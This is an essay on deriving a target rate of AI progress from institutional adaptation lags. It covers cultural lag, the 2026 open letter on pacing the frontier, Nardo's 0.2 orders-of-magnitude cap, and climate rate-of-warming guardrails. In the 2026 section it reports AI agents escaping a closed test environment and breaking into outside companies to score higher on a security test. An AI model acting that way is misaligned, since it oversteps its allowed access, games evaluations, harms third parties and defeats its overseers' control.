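# Converting Institutional Lags into a Target Rate of AI Progress

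## The idea of pacing AI by how fast institutions adapt

Pacing AI by institutional adaptation is a proposal in AI governance that AI systems should gain new abilities no faster than the institutions around them can adjust. An institution here is any standing body whose rules or routines have to change when AI changes, such as a legislature, regulator, court, firm, school, company security team, or outside evaluator that tests new models. People arguing about the speed of AI usually conclude only that it is too fast or not fast enough, but this proposal could in principle yield a speed limit, because people can try to measure how long institutions take to adjust.

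Suppose, as an analogy, that a highway department needs four years to straighten bends and replace signs after faster cars come on the market. Those four years are its adaptation lag, the time an institution takes to adjust to a change in what a technology can do. If the top speed of new cars rises by 5 miles an hour every year, the roads will always be about 20 miles an hour behind; if it rises by 2, they will be about 8 behind. This gap is the adaptation deficit. A government that can tolerate a deficit of 8 but not 20 would choose 2 miles an hour a year as its target rate, the rate of progress that its policy aims not to exceed. It would then need a pacing rule, a requirement on manufacturers that holds progress to the target, such as a ban on selling any car more than 2 miles an hour faster than the previous year's fastest.

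With AI, the same steps apply to many institutions at once, and each has its own timetable. A school that revises its exam rules every summer cannot adjust them for a model released in October until the next summer, and a legislature may need several years to pass one law.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The observation behind the proposal dates to 1922, when the American sociologist William F. Ogburn put forward the hypothesis of cultural lag. It holds that the parts of a society change at different speeds, and that laws and customs suited to an older technology stay in force long after a new one arrives. The car example is also his. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* gives a version in which road builders needed time to catch up with cars that could travel much faster than before.

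Ogburn also tried to measure a lag, and his attempt shows how hard it is to date the start. He chose workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without their having to sue. The end of the lag was easy to date, since no American state had such a law in force before 1910, 22 had one by 1915, and 40 had one by 1920. But nobody had kept statistics of early industrial accidents, so to date the start, Ogburn applied a 1913 death rate of about one per thousand workers to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. This gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought enough to justify a law. He placed the start between 1850 and 1870 and put the lag at about half a century.

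That measurement combines arithmetic with a judgement about when the country ought to have acted, and critics attacked its reliance on that judgement. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, argues that it lasted partly because it let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing impartial. Anyone who derives a speed limit for AI from a lag faces the same problem, because the limit also depends on a judgement about when institutions ought to have acted.

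Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology that moves faster than the rules meant to govern it (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018). In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, he wrote that the law was, if anything, slowing down. American food law is an example of the gap. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the ban until 1996. Marchant proposed faster and more flexible law. He considered slowing the technology itself highly unlikely, especially where it had economic or military value.

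The term has since spread to AI policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes two pacing problems, one in AI governance and one in AI safety research.

AI differs from Marchant's cases in the size of the speed-up that some researchers expect. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. Because people and institutional calendars would not speed up with the technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse offered a second version, in which the century runs at its normal speed but everybody is awake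 for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like this is likely. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is on course to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once the two are of similar size, the total would grow at close to the AI rate. They recommend preparing institutions early. They do not conclude that anyone should slow AI down, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual speed. Supporters of pacing start from the same mismatch between AI and institutions, but argue that AI should not move ten times faster if institutions cannot.

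### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years, calls to slow AI down came mostly from people outside the companies that build it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to a series of disclosures between April and July 2026. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development and reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace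 AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden".

By then the US government was already restricting individual models. Export controls took two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These were case-by-case decisions about finished products and were not meant to set a general pace for AI progress.

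On July 28 employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI at any given time. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and the total later passed 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced the text and reported that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

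The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society might need to "buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

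Amodei's published views shifted over the same summer. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he wrote, AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The remedies he proposed were mostly changes to institutions. He wanted compulsory outside testing of powerful models, patterned on aviation safety, and reform of the drug approval process, which typically takes seven to eight years, so that regulators could handle a flood of AI-designed medicines.

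By September, Amodei (2026) was also arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and that the OpenAI break-in suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he thought, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with permanent access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with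 authoritarian governments.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond came closest to stating the institutional version of the argument, in a comment that thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes at length. Hammond wrote that ordinary delays between model releases used to act as automatic buffers, giving researchers time to probe a new model and everyone else time to harden their systems, but that these buffers were disappearing. His evidence was that METR, an organisation that tests how long a task an AI can complete by itself, could no longer evaluate models beyond 13 hours, and that security teams had only a narrow window to prepare for freely downloadable models as capable as Mythos. He proposed adding artificial buffers between jumps in capability. The METR example supports the argument better than the security one because it includes a specific institution and the point at which its methods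 stopped working.

### Objections to slowing down

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is that its benefits arrive later. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, pointed to new cures and abundant robotic labour and called slowing the frontier a drastic step. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also takes this concern seriously. Fist and Khan propose narrow limits on the use of AI to automate AI research. They argue that these need not slow innovation in general, because companies could move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI and making it safer. That may reduce the delay in benefits, though it assumes that companies would redirect their resources this way. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but concedes that the trade-offs could tip against it even while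 a significant risk remains. A speed limit based only on institutional lags does not account for the benefits of faster progress, which have to be weighed before the limit can guide policy.

Rivalry is the objection that carries the most weight in Washington. American developers and officials fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China, where freely downloadable models are closing the gap. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows alone loses. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the comparison. He thinks the danger is now so large that stopping alone is rational, and that one company's stopping makes it easier for the others to follow. His conclusion depends on how dangerous the next models are, which the two sides disagree about.

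Others distrust the people who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's plan lets the industry shape its own regulation, to the advantage of the company that is currently winning. He doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If they earn a fraction of what the employees around them earn, he argued, they will end up applying for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. Bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites, have power because the government requires their presence.

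David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, distrusts the plan for a different reason. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the developers to slow down on their own if they were worried, and said that liability for harmful products should discipline them instead of a system of government approvals. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said of the fears in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Karpf's objection applies directly to any calculation. Ogburn chose the starting date that produced his half-century, and a company that could choose the starting date, or the institution to wait for, could get almost any speed limit it liked.

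### A speed limit without a number

Writers also disagree on what "pace" means. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it. Fist and Khan find the word vague and would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research.

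Few of the people calling for a slowdown attach a rate to it. The July letter contains none, and Amodei's three steps include "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" without a figure. One exception is a 2023 proposal to hold the growth of AI training to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%. Because most give no figure, it is easy to miss how widely they disagree. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote to the developers in August to demand a pause, wants a rate of zero. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a speed "still much faster than even today's rate".

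Converting an institutional lag into a target rate of AI progress requires five inputs. The first is a unit of AI progress, because "twice as capable" means nothing until someone specifies what to count. The second is an adaptation lag in years, with a defensible start and end. The third is a tolerated deficit, the largest adaptation deficit that the people setting the pace are willing to accept, which has to be chosen rather than measured. The fourth is the choice of institution, because a security team that adjusts in weeks and a legislature that takes years imply very different limits. The fifth is an assumption about how the institution responds to faster change. If a legislature under pressure acts in half its usual time, a limit based on its past record is stricter than necessary; if the pressure overwhelms it, the same limit is too loose.

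## An early proposal: 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

Cleo Nardo (2023) published *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* on 30 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed that all nations, organisations and individuals keep the growth of training runs, the computations that produce models, below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 until 2050. An order of magnitude is a tenfold increase. Nardo copied the idea from the 2°C climate target, hoping that people who disagreed about policy could still agree on one number. Nardo also wrote that society needs 5 to 10 years to adapt to a new AI system, which makes the proposal an early attempt to pair a numerical cap with an adaptation lag.

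### How the cap works

Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, every year. This is a doubling every 18 months and a hundredfold increase every decade. When Nardo wrote, the largest training runs were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, which would make them 100,000 times larger in 10 years. The same growth would take 25 years under the target.

A growth rate alone does not tell a developer how large a model may be, so Nardo also fixed a starting point of 10²⁴ operations on 1 January 2022, roughly the size of the largest runs at the time. The cap in any year Y is then:

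log₁₀(cap) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

This gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for 2026 and 10²⁵ for 2027. Solving for Y gives the date at which the cap would allow a particular model. Nardo put GPT-4 at 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which has a logarithm of 25.45. The cap's logarithm starts at 24 and takes a little over seven years to rise by 1.45, so OpenAI would have had to hold GPT-4 back until 29 March 2029. The exact date depends on the compute estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the same model, which would move the date to the middle of 2028.

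Nardo suggested measuring models by their "effective training footprint", which includes the computation in the final training run and the computation behind any earlier model the developer built on. The footprint also rises when algorithms improve. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given test score, the footprint of every model that uses the method doubles. Without this adjustment, developers could stay under the cap and still speed up by finding better methods. Nardo left open who would measure the improvements.

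### How far training has passed the cap

Developers did not slow down. Epoch AI estimates that computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, three and a half times the target. The table compares four models with the cap at the start of each model's release year.

| Model | Estimated operations | Cap that year | Times over the cap | When the cap reaches it |
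|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 | January 2024 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 18 | March 2029 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | about 125 | mid-2035 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 150 | about 2037 |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Nardo, the Grok 4 figure from Epoch AI, and the other two from Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*. All four are uncertain because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30 and that about half of all models have no estimate. But even if GPT-6 Astra took one-thirtieth of the computation Bhatia reports, it would still be five times over the cap.

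Some leading models need much less. 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken under 10²⁶ operations, and often far less. Since 10²⁶ is 16 times the 2026 cap, a few of these models may have come fairly close to the cap on a raw count, though their effective footprints would be larger. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, guessed that training methods new in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in computation. Under Nardo's definition, an improvement of that size would use up almost two and a half years of permitted growth, even without any new chips.

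### The argument from adaptation

Nardo ended the proposal by claiming that faster growth would bring little social or economic benefit, because the economy and society take 5 to 10 years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. A fuller version of the argument followed five days later.

In that version, the economy has an "adaptive limit", a maximum rate at which it can adjust to new technology. A new tool makes people better off only after prices, wages, jobs and investment have adjusted, which happens slowly, partly because workers have contracts and firms do not reprice everything at once. Nardo argued that progress faster than this limit generally adds no benefit but does add risks, from unemployment and fraud up to human extinction. By Nardo's count, OpenAI released GPT-4 about three months after ChatGPT. Nardo thought it could have waited until some time between 2028 and 2033 without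 any loss to society.

The figure of 5 to 10 years was a rough intuition. Nardo pointed out that students spend 3 to 6 years at university, employees change jobs every 5 to 10 years, and politicians face re-election on a similar timescale. Companies can survive for 5 to 10 years in an economy that no longer suits them, and big government projects take 2 to 10 years.

None of these figures measures adaptation. A four-year degree does not mean that universities need four years to adjust to AI. A lecturer can rewrite an exam in a week, while a new curriculum takes decades to reach the whole workforce. Ogburn at least tried to date the start and end of one adjustment when he estimated a lag of half a century for workers' compensation.

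A commenter also questioned the claim that faster progress brings no benefit, since programmers and researchers would use a better model within a month. Another replied that such people were a tiny minority and the average American had only a vague idea of what ChatGPT was. Both can be right, in which case a single figure for "society" covers groups whose lags differ by years.

### Where the number came from

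The 0.2 figure came from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, whose suggestion prompted the proposal. Nardo did not derive it from the 5 to 10 years, and declined to offer "any specific justification" for it so that people with different reasons could all support it. Nardo did note that training runs had grown at about this rate before AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012.

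That earlier rate probably reflects the price of computing. As one commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* explained, AI used a small, steady share of the world's computing power before the boom, so the computing used for training could grow only about as fast as computing in general. That growth rate has no obvious connection to how fast a society can adapt.

The two numbers are consistent only if one shock on the scale of ChatGPT corresponds to a 10- to 100-fold increase in AI training, because at 0.2 OOMs a year, training grows by 1 OOM in 5 years and by 2 in 10. Neither Nardo nor any of the commenters defended that assumption.

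Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-3.5, took 3 × 10²³ operations. On the estimates above, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was a little under 1 OOM, and the step to GPT-4 was about 1. If society needs 5 to 10 years for each step, the limit is between 0.1 and 0.2 OOMs a year, and Nardo's cap is at the top of that range.

But the result assumes that the steps are equally disruptive, and Nardo did not think they were. In reply to a critic, Nardo guessed that ChatGPT would move about 10% of labour into different work and that GPT-4 would move another 4%. If adaptation time is proportional to the labour that has to move, society needs only two to four years to absorb GPT-4, and the limit rises to between 0.25 and 0.5 OOMs a year. Training was already growing by 0.5 OOMs a year when Nardo called for a slowdown. So the same 5 to 10 years can lead to either a strict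 cap or no cap, depending on how much disruption a tenfold increase in training causes.

### Whether adaptation times add up

Nardo's argument also assumes that society must finish adapting to one model before starting on the next. One commenter argued that firms would adapt to ChatGPT and GPT-4 over the same years and avoid wasting money on procedures for the weaker tool. Another compared firms to developing countries that skipped landlines. A company adopting language models in 2024 would not install GPT-2 first, then GPT-3, then GPT-4.

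A six-year lag in adapting to each model does not by itself mean that developers should leave six years between models. Suppose developers release three models a year apart. Firms would finish adapting 18 years after the first release if they took the models one after another, but eight years after it if they adapted to all three at once or skipped straight to the third.

Nardo's reply shifted from firms to workers. The first countries to industrialise went through severe economic and political shocks, while later ones could copy their solutions along with the machines. When a technology is new everywhere, there are no solutions to copy. Nardo wrote that it would be better to spread the movement of labour over 5 to 10 years than to complete it in three months. This argument is stronger, because a firm can skip a model but the workers it lays off still have to find new jobs. However, it differs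 from Nardo's original claim that progress above the limit brings no benefit. If faster progress brings both benefits and larger shocks, someone has to weigh them against each other, and the adaptation time no longer determines the rate.

### Unused computing power

If training runs grow more slowly than the supply of computing power, spare capacity builds up, and anyone who breaks the cap can jump far ahead. One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* therefore wanted the cap to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another pointed out that the proposed cap already rises faster, since it doubles every 18 months, and the first commenter agreed.

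They agreed too quickly, because Moore's law concerns a single chip and companies have also been buying many more chips. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued while the cap rose only 1.58-fold a year, the number of maximum-size training runs that the world's chips could carry out would slightly more than double each year, and after four years it would be about 19 times larger. The real build-up would probably have been smaller, since developers who obeyed the cap would have had less reason to buy chips, but the comparison with Moore's law does not remove the problem.

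The first commenter also suggested a compromise, with training growing more slowly than it does now but fast enough to use up the spare capacity over time. Another would accept the spare capacity, arguing that stopping rule-breakers from exploiting it might be easier than solving alignment in a hurry. McCandlish's disclosure makes that argument harder to defend. If developers can train some of the most capable models with under 10²⁶ operations, a rule-breaker needs less hidden computing power than people had assumed, which backslashN raised as a concern about international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power.

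### Benchmarks instead of computation

Another suggestion in the comments was to limit the yearly percentage rise in the average of the best scores on a basket of benchmarks (standard tests of AI), instead of limiting computation. This would also count gains from better methods and from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Nardo liked the idea and compared it to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, but suggested keeping the limit on computation and adjusting it according to the benchmark scores.

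By the next day, the commenter who proposed the basket had noticed that developers could move into kinds of work the basket did not cover. The commenter suggested adding each new field at the low score that general-purpose language models achieved in it, then letting that score grow at the same percentage rate as the others. Somebody would still have to notice the new field in time. More recently, developers have discussed limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

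### The choice of base year

A cap needs a starting level as well as a growth rate. Adaptation time bears on how fast the cap should rise, but the starting level depends instead on how far behind society already is. Nardo started from the largest models of January 2022, which in effect treated the adaptation deficit at that date as acceptable.

Nardo had a different reason for the date. If the cap had started from the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have had a strong incentive to delay the talks. Training compute was growing fivefold a year and the cap would grow 1.58-fold, so each year of delay would have made every later cap about three times higher.

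The early date created a problem because GPT-4 already existed. A commenter objected that everyone who had not yet built such a model would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Someone replied that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had worked even though the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. The objector answered that those powers could threaten other countries with embargo or invasion, which OpenAI could not, and that several countries outside the treaty had built nuclear weapons anyway. Nardo responded that the proposal was a target, not a treaty. That postpones the question of enforcement, but even under a voluntary target, some developers would still be expected to stop while another keeps its lead.

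Moving the start to GPT-4's release in March 2023, with the same growth rate and adaptation time, would make the cap 16 times higher in every later year. By December 2026 it would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Most of that year's Claude models would then comply on a raw count. GPT-6 Astra would be about six times over the cap, compared with about 100 times over Nardo's original cap for the same month.

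One commenter asked why the cap should rise on a fixed schedule, and preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI better. The commenter said that climate targets do not include a fixed temperature increase per decade. Nardo answered that the target would amount to a moratorium until 2029 anyway, since GPT-4 had overshot it. The commenter was right about the 2°C target, which limits total warming, but climate scientists had proposed limits on the rate of warming well before governments adopted that target.

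## How climate scientists set a tolerable rate of warming

The 2°C target that Nardo copied doesn't limit the rate of warming, but an older Dutch target did. According to *Limits to warming* (Heij, Strengers and colleagues, 2005), the Dutch government adopted three limits in 1991: warming of at most 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature, sea-level rise of at most 50 cm, and warming of less than 0.1°C per decade. Scientists had proposed the rate limit because they were asking how fast ecosystems could adjust. Their work over the following 15 years is the fullest attempt so far to derive a limit on the rate of change from how fast something can adapt.

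### A time frame for ecosystems

In 1992, governments agreed a UN climate convention that put time to adapt into international law. Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* commits them to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. They should reach that level "within a time-frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally", and soon enough to protect food production and sustainable economic development. The article gives no figure for the level or the time.

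A limit on the rate of warming, 0.1°C per decade, already existed. *The safe landing approach* (Swart, Berk and colleagues, 1998) describes this limit as a cautious choice made from an ecological point of view and cites *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, a 1990 report edited by Rijsberman and Swart, as its source. The report came from a group that preceded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Its contributors met in Rotterdam for three days in April 1990, where they agreed on a set of indicators and targets and wrote the summary. Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart proposed the same figure in 1991, and later authors called it arbitrary.

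The limit was strict. In 1990 the IPCC predicted that if emissions continued as usual, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade over the next century (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C), faster than at any time in the previous 10,000 years. The measured rate for the 1970s and 1980s was 0.13°C per decade, so warming already exceeded the limit when scientists proposed it, much as GPT-4 already exceeded Nardo's cap.

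### How fast vegetation can move

Swart and colleagues later checked the number against IMAGE, a Dutch computer model that divides the world's land into cells half a degree wide and calculates which type of vegetation suits each cell's climate and soil. When the climate of a cell changes enough to suit a different type, the existing vegetation is at risk. How long the new type takes to arrive and grow depends on the distance to the nearest source of seed, how far the seeds spread, and how many years the plants need to mature. Deserts replace other vegetation with almost no delay, grass and shrubs need less than 20 years, and forests need much longer.

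This gives an adaptation lag that starts when the climate no longer suits the old vegetation and ends when the new vegetation has established itself. Swart and colleagues ran the model for eight scenarios, six of which appear below. Warming is measured from 1990.

| Scenario | Warming per decade, 1990–2050 | Total warming by 2100 | Vegetation at risk by 2100 | Year when half has adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
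| High emissions, no climate policy | 0.29°C | 3.4°C | 46% | after 2100 |
| Medium emissions, no climate policy | 0.25°C | 2.8°C | 41% | after 2100 |
| CO₂ held at 650 parts per million | 0.21°C | 2.0°C | 32% | 2070 |
| CO₂ held at 450 parts per million | 0.17°C | 1.3°C | 23% | 2050 |
| CO₂ held at 350 parts per million | 0.12°C | 0.7°C | 16% | 2045 |
| Emissions cut by 1% a year | 0.04°C | 0.3°C | 8% | 2030 |

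Swart and colleagues concluded that more than half of the affected ecosystems could adapt before 2050 if warming stayed below 0.1°C per decade. Between 0.1 and 0.2°C, adaptation would take much longer, and above 0.2°C it would not happen within the century. Only rates below 0.05°C kept the overall damage low. They warned that even this might be too optimistic, because natural and man-made barriers can stop plants from spreading.

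The scenarios that warm fastest also warm the most, which weakens the table as evidence for a speed limit. It can't show how much of the damage comes from the speed of warming and how much from the final temperature. Separating these effects would have required two scenarios that reached the same temperature at different dates.

In 2004 Rik Leemans and Bas Eickhout used the IMAGE model to estimate how much of the affected vegetation would adapt within a century at different rates of warming, given how fast each type of plant can spread. At 0.1°C per decade, 50% of affected ecosystems and 36% of affected forests adapted. At 0.3°C per decade, the shares fell to 30% and 17%. These estimates still don't separate the effect of the rate of warming from that of total warming, because a century at 0.1°C per decade adds 1°C and a century at 0.3°C per decade adds 3°C.

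The percentages also understate the difference, because they are shares of the affected ecosystems only, and faster warming affects more ecosystems. Tripling the rate of warming raises the share that fails to adapt from 50% to 70%. If it also doubles the affected area, the area that fails to adapt becomes 2.8 times as large.

Leemans and Eickhout found that the share of ecosystems that can keep up declines gradually as warming speeds up, with no threshold at which they suddenly begin to fail. Heij and colleagues similarly concluded that the effects on ecosystems increase with the level of warming, without an obvious break.

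The model estimates the losses at each rate of warming, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable. The IPCC (2007) likewise treats the definition of dangerous interference with the climate as partly a value judgement for policymakers. A government willing to accept that only half of the affected ecosystems would adapt could choose 0.1°C per decade. Leemans and Eickhout thought most forests would need less than 0.05°C per decade, so 1°C of warming would take more than two centuries. In *Extreme weather*, a report for the conservation group WWF, Leemans and van Vliet called for that stricter limit and a maximum of 1.5°C of warming in total.

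Swart and colleagues presented their method at a series of workshops in Delft, where delegates could try out different limits, and reported that everyone there understood "safe" to be very subjective. Bert Bolin, a former chair of the IPCC, was less comfortable with the name and asked how anyone could talk about a safe landing "when we don't know where the airport is".

### Working backwards from a tolerable climate

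The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) turned limits like these into a formal method, which it first used in a 1995 statement. *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, by Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, set out the mathematics in 1999. The method starts from the warming that people are willing to accept and calculates the emissions that would keep the world within that limit. Most climate models of the time worked in the other direction, calculating the warming that would result from a given path of emissions.

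Füssel (2003), in *Impacts Analysis for Inverse Integrated Assessments of Climate Change*, calls the limits guardrails. A guardrail is a limit fixed in advance that no acceptable path may cross, whereas in a cost-benefit analysis a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. ICLIPS, a later computer model that Füssel helped build, had one guardrail for damage to vegetation and another for the cost of cutting emissions in each region. Any path that stays within both limits counts as acceptable, and politicians can choose among those paths on other grounds.

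The WBGU based its guardrail for the level of warming on past temperatures. Over recent ice ages and the warm periods between them, the average global temperature had ranged from 10.4°C to 16.1°C, and today's ecosystems had developed within that range. The council added half a degree at each end, which set the upper limit at 16.6°C. The pre-industrial average was 14.6°C, so this allowed 2°C of warming.

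The guardrail for the rate came from a second principle, that climate change must not impose excessive costs. The council had no established formula for how those costs depend on speed, so it assumed one. Damage rises with the square of the rate, which means that warming twice as fast does four times the damage. Within the last degree below the ceiling, the same rate does more and more damage as the remaining room shrinks. If damage may never exceed a fixed maximum, the permitted rate follows:

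- up to 1°C above the pre-industrial temperature: rate ≤ 0.2°C per decade
- from 1°C to 2°C above it: rate ≤ 0.2 × √(2 − W) °C per decade, where W is the warming so far

The tolerable rate of warming falls as total warming approaches the 2°C ceiling. It is 0.14°C per decade at 1.5°C, 0.1°C per decade at 1.75°C, and zero at 2°C.

### Where 0.2°C per decade came from

The council based its limit of 0.2°C per decade, twice the ecological figure, on economic damage. If CO₂ doubled over a century and the climate were only mildly sensitive to it, the world would warm by about 2°C, or 0.2°C per decade. Some economists had estimated that a doubling would cost about 2% of GDP, but they left out droughts, floods and storms, and the way warming can worsen other problems such as soil degradation. Petschel-Held and colleagues therefore argued that the true cost was closer to 4 to 5%.

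They considered that a reasonable upper limit on what a society could bear, citing German reunification as evidence. In the early 1990s, West Germany transferred a similar share of GDP to the East every year, which brought the country close to the limit of what it could afford.

Hardly any of this concerns the speed of adaptation. The economists had estimated the cost of a change in the level of CO₂, and the council converted that change into a speed by spreading the warming evenly over ten decades. The comparison with reunification shows what one rich country could afford for a few years, which may differ greatly from what Bangladesh could afford for a century. Petschel-Held and colleagues acknowledged that the number was an expert evaluation and said that choosing such limits was not a task for science alone.

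They defended the approach by arguing that governments usually work this way. When countries agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and later sulphur emissions, they set limits after a fairly rough scientific assessment, without comparing costs and benefits in detail. This is a fair description of politics, but it does not show that a particular limit is correct. Petschel-Held and colleagues conceded that a hard limit fits standard economic theory only if damage rises extremely steeply just beyond it.

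### From a rate to a carbon budget

The group used a climate model with only three equations to work back from tolerable warming to emissions. The first adds up emissions over time. The second calculates how much of that carbon is in the air, allowing for what the oceans absorb. In the third, temperature rises with the concentration of CO₂, but more slowly as the planet warms.

If all change stops at the 2°C ceiling, CO₂ has to settle at 429 parts per million in the long run, which corresponds to 1,975 billion tonnes of carbon emitted since industrialisation began. People had emitted 426 billion tonnes by 1995, leaving a budget of about 1,550 billion tonnes, less than half of the estimated 3,500 billion tonnes in the world's fossil fuels.

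How soon people could use the budget depended on the rate limit and on how quickly the oceans absorbed carbon. When the group used the model to find the largest possible emissions, the result was an absurd path that began by releasing 125 billion tonnes at once, almost 16 years of emissions at the 1995 rate. This immediately raised the rate of warming to the limit, and later emissions kept it there. The guardrails allowed this, so the group added a requirement that emissions change smoothly. The WBGU's recommended path then allowed 370 billion tonnes by 2050 and 585 billion by 2100. Only 38% of the total budget was available in the first century.

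The group also tried the stricter, ecological limit of 0.1°C per decade. Assuming that the world could change its emissions by at most 2% a year, they found no path that met this limit, because emissions could not fall fast enough. Meeting it would have required steeper cuts, and anyone who thought those impossible would have had to accept faster warming.

Even with a limit of 0.2°C per decade, emissions could keep growing as usual for at most 15 years, and would then have to fall by 2% a year for a long time. If governments began at once, they could take up to 30 years to change course.

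The American economist Gary Yohe estimated the cost of staying within the German window in *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach* (1997). Under his middle forecast of emissions, warming peaks at 0.223°C per decade, barely over the limit. But keeping warming inside the window under that forecast required a carbon tax of about $40 a ton in 1997, rising to nearly $960 by 2100, at a total cost of $17.4 trillion in 1990 dollars. Allowing for uncertainty about future emissions and about which window governments would finally choose, Yohe put the expected cost of aiming for the German window until 2020 at about $21 trillion. He suggested attributing this cost to the rate limit, because that limit takes effect before the temperature ceiling does.

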